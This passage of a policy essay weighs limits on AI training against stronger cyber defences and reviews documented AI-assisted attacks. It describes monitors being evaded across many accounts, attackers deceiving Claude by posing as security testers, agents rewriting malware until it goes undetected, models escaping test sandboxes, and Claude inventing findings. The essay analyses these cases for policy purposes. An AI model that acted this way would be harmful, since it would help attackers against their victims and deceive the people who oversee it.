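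The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, so neither the auditor nor the government can use it to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The four layers resemble what Anthropic proposed in June, but without the public reports and enforcement.

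### Restricting a subject: cryptography

Governments can also try to restrict one kind of research. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for codes and electronic spying, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Any further work would go to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

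The two companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announces no pause. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A restriction by subject restricts much less work than a limit on training, since it leaves medicine, translation and nearly everything else alone. It also covers models that already exist. But the NSA asked only two companies, and any sufficiently capable model can work on ciphers even if its developer has no team for it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the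 research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Defenders need the research as well, since they can't replace a weak cipher until someone discovers it is weak.

### Which proposals count compute

Anthropic's framework, like Amodei's June essay, uses compute only to decide which developers have to test their models, not to limit training. It covers developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests that lawmakers might then add a threshold based on what models can do.

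The financial test exempts small companies, which partly addresses Sacks's complaint that safeguards for advanced systems could burden them more than large ones. But it would also exempt a well-funded start-up that trained a model with several times 10^25 FLOP, earned little from it and spent $900 million a year on research.

The other proposals use different criteria for whom they cover. The Future of Life Institute's summary identifies dangerous systems by what they can do and gives no compute figure. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, and Mascellino's account of its terms gives no compute figure either. The NSA based its request on the subject of the research.

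### Where safeguards and access controls fail

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its expert testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had examined. Supporters of access controls reply that the developer can still catch an attacker who gets past a refusal, because an intrusion can take hundreds of requests and the developer can monitor them all and close the account. If an attacker makes 200 suspicious requests and the monitors have an independent 2 per cent chance of catching each one, the attacker's chance of avoiding detection is 0.98^200, or about 1.8 per cent.

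Real attackers would do better than that, because they can spread the work over many accounts, and a method that hides one request from the monitors will probably hide others. Detecting an attack also helps little if the theft has already happened. These safeguards should therefore work best against people with little skill or patience. An intelligence agency can employ experts as good as the institute's, but such an agency also needs the model least.

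Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and run it where no developer can see. They have to be tested before release, since nobody can recall the files afterwards. A law could require this of domestic developers but not foreign ones. A national limit on training has the same weakness, so both approaches need other countries to join in. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models for a planned US federal review.

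The other gap is the period before release, when a company may use a new model internally for months. During that time the model can cause harm or a spy can steal it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A rule that applies only on the day of release would not have prevented these incidents.

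Several supporters would therefore test models earlier. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. The federal review that Fortune described would reportedly last 30 days, during which the model would be kept in a high-security environment and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. Earlier testing would still carry risk, because these break-ins happened during tests, so evaluators need secure test environments as much as they need good tests.

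Theft is the most damaging failure, because a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) escapes the vetting, the monitoring and the account bans. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, but that is a smaller obstacle for a state than for a gang. Anthropic would require developers to protect their weights against outsiders and their own staff, regularly attack their own defences, and tell the government what they find. If Lifland and colleagues are right that American developers are far from able to keep out a foreign state, access controls can keep a model from criminals for a while, but they can't be relied on to keep it from the best-equipped attackers.

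## The case for strengthening defences and leaving training free

Capable models will probably reach skilled attackers eventually, whether a spy steals the files or a foreign company releases something similar. Some people conclude that governments should leave training unrestricted and focus on securing the systems that attackers target. They argue that most AI-assisted attacks exploit weaknesses the victims could have fixed long ago, so fixing them would prevent more harm than holding back models. They also argue that limiting training would deny defenders their best tools, because defenders use capable models to find those weaknesses.

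The first reason doesn't rule out a limit, since a government could pay hospitals to update their computers and cap training runs as well. The case for leaving training free therefore rests mostly on the second reason, that a limit would hurt defenders more than attackers.

### Old weaknesses

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on attacks by AI agents, titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported the agency's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

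Even very capable models often break in by simple methods. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. An organisation that had changed those details would have blocked that route for weak and strong models alike.

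Suppose that criminals using AI make 1,000 break-ins a year, 900 of them through known weaknesses and 100 through flaws that a model discovered. If organisations fix half of the known weaknesses, they prevent up to 450 break-ins, though fewer in practice because some attackers who fail at an easy target will try a harder one. A training limit that somehow removed every newly discovered flaw would prevent 100, and criminals would go on using existing models to exploit the known weaknesses. The proportions could change as models improve, and in December the NCSC itself published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

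These weaknesses have lasted because fixing them costs money. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. A former head of the agency told Computer Weekly that he increasingly sympathised with the view that companies' reluctance to invest is the biggest threat, though he thinks companies mostly behave rationally. If he is right, advice alone won't change much. A company pays the full cost of improving its security but shares the benefit with its customers and suppliers, so governments may have to supply money or set requirements.

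British officials faced a similar choice over the source code of public services, which departments often publish. AI makes it easier to search that code for flaws, and some organisations have responded by hiding their own code. The government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, recommends publishing by default and setting a minimum standard for maintenance and repair. According to the guidance, most of the risk comes from how people design, configure and control access to a service, and less from whether outsiders can read the code. People who oppose limits on training make much the same argument about models.

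### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for strengthening society against AI risks in general instead of relying on control of the technology. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. In cybersecurity, resilience includes keeping attackers out, limiting what they can reach once inside, and recovering quickly afterwards. A criminal who locks a hospital's records does less harm if the hospital can restore them from a backup in a day, however the criminal got in.

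They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In that case, a defence that depends on keeping models away from attackers would eventually fail, while a working backup would still be useful. They also believe that the pace of change in society depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

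Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they object to making it the main way to keep society safe. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics do this.

Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations adapt slowly also creates a difficulty for their own side, because it applies to the hospitals and councils that need to strengthen their defences. A criminal gang has no procurement rules and can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, but reform takes time too, and supporters of a limit on training say the limit is meant to provide that time.

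### What AI has done for defenders

The British government has used AI to find flaws in its own code. *When AI leaves the lab* says that in the first pilot, officials met weekly to scan departments' public code with frontier models. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by June they had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in code from nine departments.

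A second pilot followed, and the two became known as Project Dromos. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that they produced 1,352 findings in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. One of the findings might have let an outsider run malicious code on a government digital service. The government says it has fixed all the critical findings and has seen no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 1,352. It is spending another £24 million to extend the programme.

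The total is hard to interpret because the government has not said how many of the findings were serious. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) referred to "potential" vulnerabilities, some of which may never have been usable in an attack. The figures also don't show whether attackers now succeed less often. In late November, an attack that may have involved AI tools affected the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution.

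The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a smaller exercise that gives a better idea of the costs. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its engineers describe spending two weeks using several models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. They tried three methods:

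- A model read the source code and reported possible flaws. This was easy to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort them, so it ended up taking the most human time.
- A model acted as an agent and tried to break through the platform's internal barriers on its own.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action and followed the best leads by hand.

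The second and third methods both found a serious mistake in the platform's settings. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole route for less than £150, and the project used less than £1,000 of model time in total. The engineers also learned that their basic alarm system had not detected the agents, though a more advanced one had flagged some of their activity.

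An attacker could buy the same search for £150, but would first have to get a researcher's level of access and would not normally have the private code. Defenders already have both, and they can work on a copy where mistakes do no harm.

These results only partly support the claim that a limit on training would disarm defenders. The most capable models did best at combining several flaws into one attack route, which suggests that defenders would lose something if the next generation were delayed. But AISI reports that every model it used found something worth fixing, and it thinks any recent model would help most defenders. An organisation that has never used AI to search its systems for flaws could start with existing models, which most proposed limits would leave in use.

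*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives a better example of what defenders could lose. On 30 November Anthropic published weaknesses that its AI had found in some lattice-based ciphers, part of a leading family of codes designed to resist future quantum computers. Attacking systems now in use this way would take a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions", so designers have time to choose larger keys or a stronger variant. If the research had gone more slowly, designers would have learned of the weaknesses later and had less time to respond.

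Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in demand for cryptography, but her argument can be judged on its merits. It depends on a long gap between finding a weakness and being able to use it. Ciphers often have such a gap, but a criminal may be able to use a newly found flaw in ordinary software the same day. She also defends research rather than the training of larger models, so her argument applies to training only if new models would find weaknesses that today's can't.

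Software makers also seem to be finding and fixing more flaws. Martin reported in September that they had issued software patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks yet. He gave no figure for the patches, and the NCSC has since reported more attacks. The record rates could mean that software is becoming safer, or that AI is exposing old flaws faster than users can install the patches.

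### What a threshold costs small developers

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, objects to the rules for a different reason. On 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation, Sacks criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, so he thinks it would subject small companies to rules meant for the most advanced systems. EconoTimes reports that he argued richer companies could more easily afford to comply, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

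MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. At the same price, a run at the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million and a run of 10^27 FLOP about $1 billion. If testing, reports and lawyers cost $2 million whatever the size of the model, they would add 20 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and 0.2 per cent to the cost of the larger one. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and a fixed threshold will cover more of them. In October Sacks wrote that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier.

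This objection applies to a low threshold with fixed duties and is weaker against a limit on training. California's SB 27 would help small developers catch up by capping research compute only at the largest ones. The ban that MIRI proposes would start at a tenth of the threshold Sacks criticises, but it would stop large developers as well as small ones.

Sacks doesn't object to companies slowing down by choice. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that he had advised the two companies to do so and to stop asking for anything in return. He would rather let people sue over harm from AI products than have officials approve models. The European Union's strict rules on product liability start on 9 December.

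Liability works better for a faulty car than for a cyberattack. A hospital that sued an AI developer after an attack would probably have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. Uplift is so hard to measure because it requires the same comparison. The hospital would also need to know which model the criminals used. If it was an open-weight model from a foreign company, the hospital might have nobody it could practically sue.

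### The charge that leading companies gain

Sacks's point about costs leads to the common accusation that leading developers ask for regulation because it protects them from competition. Together, the criticisms of Anthropic's draft bill make this more plausible. Sacks thinks the draft covers too many companies, while safety advocates think it makes models too hard to block. Both could be right, and a law that required plenty of paperwork but rarely blocked a release would suit a large company that could afford to comply.

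Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. That hardly answers the accusation. The financial test in Anthropic's June framework is a better reply, because it would put no new duties on most of the small developers Sacks is concerned about.

Supporters of stricter limits also reply that MIRI and Public Citizen sell no AI models and want rules that would burden the leading companies with far more than paperwork. A cap on research compute would reduce the work that keeps those companies ahead. Some of the opponents have interests too. Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain when start-ups have fewer duties. The accusation is a good reason to check who pays for a particular rule, but it is little evidence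 about whether the danger is real.

### Whether AI favours attackers

If attackers gain more than defenders from each new model, leaving training free makes everyone less safe, however good the new tools are. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives one reason to expect attackers to gain more in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September blog post. He starts from a saying in the field that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

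An attacker's agent can easily tell whether it has got in, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, since a quiet week may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. It also works on systems that people are using, where a bad repair can cut off the staff's remote access or stop part of the business, the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that a company's board would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that it can't reprimand an attacker.

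If an unsupervised agent had made one repair for each of the 1,352 findings in Project Dromos, and 1 per cent of the repairs had broken something, the government would have caused about 14 failures in its own services. An attacker whose agent fails 99 times out of 100 loses only some time and computing power.

Chismon's reasoning applies most to repairs and to decisions made during an attack. Searching for flaws is safer, as AISI showed by working on a copy of its platform. Chismon advises defenders to begin with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and to judge other uses partly by whether they could undo a mistake. He says they should also keep improving their security in the traditional way. The NCSC is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield, but according to Martin, Chismon admits that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

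CNAS argued in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, but that this might change. One reason it gave was that the best models are becoming more expensive to run. This is a bigger problem for defenders, who have to protect everything, than for attackers, who need only one way in.

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, 50 of which contain a flaw that a £1,000 search would find. The company can spend £100,000, so it searches 100 systems chosen at random and fixes 5 flaws on average. An attacker with £10,000 searches 10 systems. Before the company's search, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw was 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Afterwards it is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37 per cent. The company's search cost ten times as much as the attacker's but reduced the risk by only about 3 percentage points.

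If the same search costs £10, the company can cover all 1,000 systems for £10,000 and fix all 50 flaws. The attacker then finds nothing with that method. So whether AI favours attackers depends partly on the price of a good search. That price falls as models get cheaper to run, and rises when a new, more expensive model finds flaws that the old ones missed.

This supports the case for a limit more than opponents of a limit usually admit. If developers stopped training stronger models for a while, existing models would probably keep getting cheaper to run, and defenders could finish searching their systems for flaws before a better model exposed new ones. This would work only if the limit held for attackers too.

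Defenders can reduce the imbalance without a limit on training compute. They can search their most valuable systems for flaws first, as long as attackers can't reach those systems through neglected ones. They can also share costs. If 10,000 organisations use the same program and its maker spends £1 million searching it, the cost is £100 per organisation. Sharing costs this way doesn't help with mistakes in an organisation's own settings, like the one AISI found, because no software maker can fix those from outside.

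### How to find out which side gains more

CNAS thinks the balance between attackers and defenders can be measured and that policy can change it. A useful measure would be the share of attempted break-ins that succeed against organisations that use the newest models to search their own systems. Counting patches or attacks won't measure the balance, and attacks may rise simply because more people are trying. If the success rate fell from one generation of models to the next, better models would be helping prepared defenders, and a limit on training would deprive them of further gains. A rising rate would mean that attackers were gaining even on the best prepared, which would make the case for a limit much stronger.

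The expansion of Project Dromos would be a good opportunity to test whether better models help attackers or defenders more. The government could choose at random which systems to search first, then hire expert testers with the newest models to attack both the searched and unsearched systems. Suppose the testers got into 30 of every 100 unsearched systems and 10 of every 100 searched ones. A year later, the government would search the same group again with newer models and give the testers those models too. If the testers then got into 40 of every 100 unsearched systems but only 8 of every 100 searched ones, better models would have helped the defenders who used them. If they got into 40 and 25, attackers would have gained more, even where defenders had the same tools.

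## What AI did in documented attacks by states and criminals

No government has yet run an experiment like that, so most public knowledge of AI in real attacks comes from case reports by AI companies, security firms, victims and governments, each of which sees a different part of an attack. The reports often describe in detail what the model did, but they cover much less of what the same attacker could have done without it. We have to infer that from the attacker's training, money and earlier attacks.

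### How far to trust each kind of source

An AI company's logs record what attackers asked for, what the model produced and, if the model worked as an agent, which commands it ran. No other source gives better evidence of what a model did. But the logs leave out anything the attackers did by hand, with ordinary hacking tools or with another company's model, and they often aren't enough to confirm what the victim lost.

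AI companies' reports also cover only the misuse that the companies caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all found through automated safeguards or its own investigations. An attacker who avoided both, or who ran an open-weight model at home, isn't in that sample. The sample would also underrepresent professionals if they were harder to catch than amateurs. For example, if 100 amateurs and 20 professionals misused a model, and the company caught 80 per cent of the amateurs but only 20 per cent of the professionals, it could study 80 amateurs and 4 professionals. Professionals would make up about 5 per cent of its cases but about 17 per cent of the attackers.

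By contrast, the cases companies choose to publish would make AI-assisted crime look more advanced than it is if readers took them for a fair sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

Companies have commercial interests too. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces findings about autonomous attacks alongside a Google product to defend against them. Anthropic argues for regulation, and evidence of danger helps its argument, though it also has reason to play down what criminals do with its own product. I would not dismiss a detailed case report because of these interests, but they are a good reason to look for independent confirmation.

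Forensic investigators, who examine a victim's computers after an attack, can often work out how the attacker got in, how quickly they moved and what they took. They find it harder to tell who or what chose the commands, because a burst of activity at three in the morning could come from an AI agent or an old script. Unless the attacker leaves prompts or an agent's files behind, investigators may only be able to guess at AI's role. Forensic cases also come only from victims who noticed the attack and allowed the findings to be published, and a victim may prefer to blame the attacker's skill rather than its own failure to install updates.

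Governments are best placed to identify who carried out an attack, because they have intelligence that companies lack. But they rarely publish that intelligence, and they may have diplomatic reasons to name one country and not another. They also depend on what victims report. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC finds that today's attack agents are noisy and easy to detect. Officials therefore probably hear about clumsy AI attacks more often than careful ones.

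The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined evidence from the use of Google's Gemini models, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins.

### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions.

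The attackers had built a system that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing a client's defences. Once given a target, Claude mapped the network, searched for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

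Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This is a share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. If staff time was the group's only constraint, and Claude did 80 per cent of the work, the same staff could run 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times as many intrusions, or 10 times as many at 90 per cent. The true gain was probably smaller, since people had to build the system and check its results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

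Outsiders doubted the account from the start. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else does. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic had also overstated the attack's speed. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

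More seriously, nobody outside Anthropic could check its account of the 2025 campaign, which rests on the company's own logs. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other investigators use to recognise the same group. Its September 2026 report does include such traces for most of its cases.

Even if we accept the account in full, it shows only throughput uplift. A well-funded state group used mostly open-source tools, which any security tester can download, to attack the kinds of organisations such groups have attacked for years. With more staff or time, it could probably have done the same without AI. Anthropic said in 2025 that groups with less experience and money could "now potentially" run attacks on this scale. The criminal cases from 2026 are a better test of that prediction than this case.

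### The Russian-aligned campaign against Ukraine and Europe

The Russian-aligned campaign in Anthropic's September 2026 report is better documented. Anthropic links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Most targets were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe: ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and companies that make military drones.

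Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count also includes organisations that appeared only in the attacker's plans or reconnaissance. The confirmed losses are still serious. The attacker copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took mail from at least eight organisations through a separate platform for spying on cloud email. It stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

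Claude helped at every stage. It gathered information for target lists, set up the infrastructure for deceptive emails, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Most unusually, when a security product began to detect the attacker's malware, AI agents altered the malware and tested it until it went undetected. A person still made each targeting decision and refined the automated work when necessary.

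This last job matters to defenders because detection used to delay attackers. Suppose a security company takes two days to recognise new malware, and the attacker's programmers take ten days to replace it. The attacker can operate undetected for two days out of every twelve. If an agent replaces the malware in two hours, the attacker is undetected nearly all the time. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory", and gives no figure for how long the rebuilt malware lasted.

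Microsoft independently described part of this campaign in a July 2026 report on the attacker's method. The attacker had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels and used them to send malware to guests. We still rely on Anthropic's logs for what AI did in the attack.

Midnight Blizzard broke into American government departments in 2020 without AI agents, through an update to software made by SolarWinds. Groups like this routinely use custom malware, steal mailboxes and send deceptive emails. AI seems to have let a few operators do the work of a larger staff, and do it faster. I consider this strong evidence of throughput uplift, and the uplift was harmful because the attacker was reading the mail of Ukraine's suppliers during a war.

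### State groups in Google's reports

Most state groups that Google describes used AI in more limited ways. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February reported that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. Google had found no state group that used Gemini to automate a large part of an attack, as CyberScoop noted at the time. Google's analyst John Hultquist suggested this was partly because spies want to stay hidden, and a fast, noisy agent may give them away. He expected small criminal groups to gain more from AI than states.

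By September some of this had changed. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* goes through the groups in Google's report of that month:

- One Chinese group was experimenting with an automated system for breaking into computers and working inside them afterwards.
- A second Chinese group, Basin Castle, used language models to study valuable targets, translate deceptive messages, write malware and fix commands that failed.
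- A third, Ravine Castle, used Gemini from intelligence gathering through to propaganda, and asked it how to leak stolen data anonymously to journalists.
- An Iranian group, Calanque Ion, looked for email addresses and translated its lures into local languages.
- A North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, used AI at several stages of stealing cryptocurrency.

Only the first of these involves automation on a scale comparable to the campaigns Anthropic described, and Google called it an experiment. Basin Castle and Calanque Ion mostly used AI for the office work and routine programming of an intrusion. A state agency could have hired translators and programmers for this, and the best-known groups already had them. Translation may matter more than it sounds, because a small group with no Persian or Korean speaker can now write to victims in those languages. But SecurityWeek's summary doesn't connect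 any of these uses to a particular loss, so they are evidence that states use AI, but only weak evidence about what states gain from it.

The September report's clearest example of AI speeding up an attack involved a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the campaign compromised thousands of credentials. TeamPCP had been attacking widely used open-source software since March and wrote its own malware, so it already had the skills for a campaign like this, and AI saved it time.

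In November Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems with many agents. States may have overcome Hultquist's objection about noise, or criminals may account for most of the change.

### The Binance theft

On about 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The theft took minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. This is the largest loss of any case here, but the amount stolen does not measure how much AI helped the attackers.

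The official statements are good evidence of who committed the theft, and the FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses the thieves used, so other people can trace the money. But the statements provide no evidence that AI helped. Greig describes thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions after the theft, though ordinary software can automate transfers without AI.

Details of the break-in itself come from the victim, Binance. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance was looking into an engineer's compromised laptop. Futurism's later account of the company's investigation (November 2026) described months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that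 hijacking the tool was the only new part of the attack, and that the thieves could have taken every other step without AI.

TraderTraitor's record supports him. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and that theft also began with a compromised developer's computer. The group has shown that it can spend months deceiving one employee and then steal a fortune in a few minutes, so the Binance attack can be explained without a capable AI model.

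Segal's conclusion is open to two objections. First, the thieves might have used AI to write their messages or plan the theft without leaving a trace on Binance's computers, so a victim's investigation would miss it. Second, hijacking the victim's tool is itself a way of getting AI to do an attacker's work. The second objection is fair, but it supports a different remedy, which is that Binance could have limited what its tool was allowed to reach. A limit on training would not have protected the money unless the tool's own capability made the difference, which nobody has shown.

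### The extortion of 17 organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included health services, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

The model helped find targets, collect passwords and get through networks. It also chose which files to steal, studied victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote frightening ransom notes, all jobs that an experienced extortionist would once have done. In its later report on the Chinese campaign, Anthropic compared that campaign with this case, in which the extortionist had started from compromised remote-access accounts and people "remained very much in the loop".

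Criminal gangs were stealing and ransoming data long before this, and they usually divide the work between people with different skills. One sells access to a company's network, another breaks in, and a third negotiates. An individual with enough money could have hired that help. Using Claude, the extortionist ran the whole business alone, which is a large saving and might well be capability uplift for someone who had neither the skills nor the partners. Anthropic's logs can show that Claude did the work, but not how well this person would have managed without it, so the case is weaker evidence of uplift than its fame suggests. We also know more about how much the extortionist demanded than about how much, if anything, victims paid.

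### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a collective already known for stealing data from many large companies and threatening to leak it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several operators it suspects are affiliates of the group. They worked separately but in much the same way.

The operators got in mostly with stolen or carelessly exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and access keys that the developers had left inside. A conventional program can do such a search. AI mattered more after the break-in. The operators gave Claude a general aim, such as finding valuable customer data, and let it work out how the victim's systems fitted together, write the necessary programs and try again when something failed. Anthropic says that the operators often didn't understand the systems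 they were stealing from.

The damage was large:

- From a technology provider they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.
- At an airline they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.
- Through one software company they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- After a breach at a software provider they copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

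In another attack, the operators went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

Copying 2,100 sets of tokens in 34 hours comes to about one a minute, and a person with a well-written script could go faster. AI removed the harder work of quickly writing a suitable script for an unfamiliar system, then doing the same at the next company.

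ShinyHunters could already rob large companies, so I think AI helped the collective do more of what it could already do. Some affiliates, though, may have done things they couldn't have done alone. Their mixed discipline fits that reading, since one of them left the address of his own server and several passwords exposed. But plenty of skilled criminals are careless, and an affiliate who lacked a skill could have asked a colleague who had it. Anthropic's evidence that the affiliates didn't understand their victims' systems is suggestive, but I would want to know how they worked before they had Claude.

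### The Chinese undergraduates' exploit operation

A group in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, offers better evidence on that point because Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates in computing and communications engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic says only that two of several operators were students, though Otto describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates.

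The attackers targeted about 50 organisations in education, retail, energy, finance, government and other fields. They took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Some of their AI agents collected public documents on military and political subjects on a schedule, without human supervision. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but doesn't report that the Chinese state ordered it.

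The most important part was the search for zero-days. The group set up agents that worked around the clock. The agents examined the software inside security products and network equipment, guessed where flaws might be, and tested the guesses on copies in the group's laboratory. People built the system, read its results and took over for some break-ins. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another turned up several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its laboratory.

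A couple of students with some training would not normally find several zero-days in a security product while also running intrusions. So this looks to me like capability uplift, though I have three reservations. The dozen findings were possible flaws, and some may not have been usable. The students weren't beginners, and their more experienced colleagues may have guided the research. And a Chinese security company might have taught them the same skills in a few years, in which case AI gave them those skills sooner.

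None of this changes the judgment much, because an attacker who can do next month what would have taken years of training has gained a capability as far as the victims are concerned. We don't know how much harm the zero-days did. The group tried exploits against equipment owned by several governments, but Anthropic doesn't trace any particular theft to one of the zero-days.

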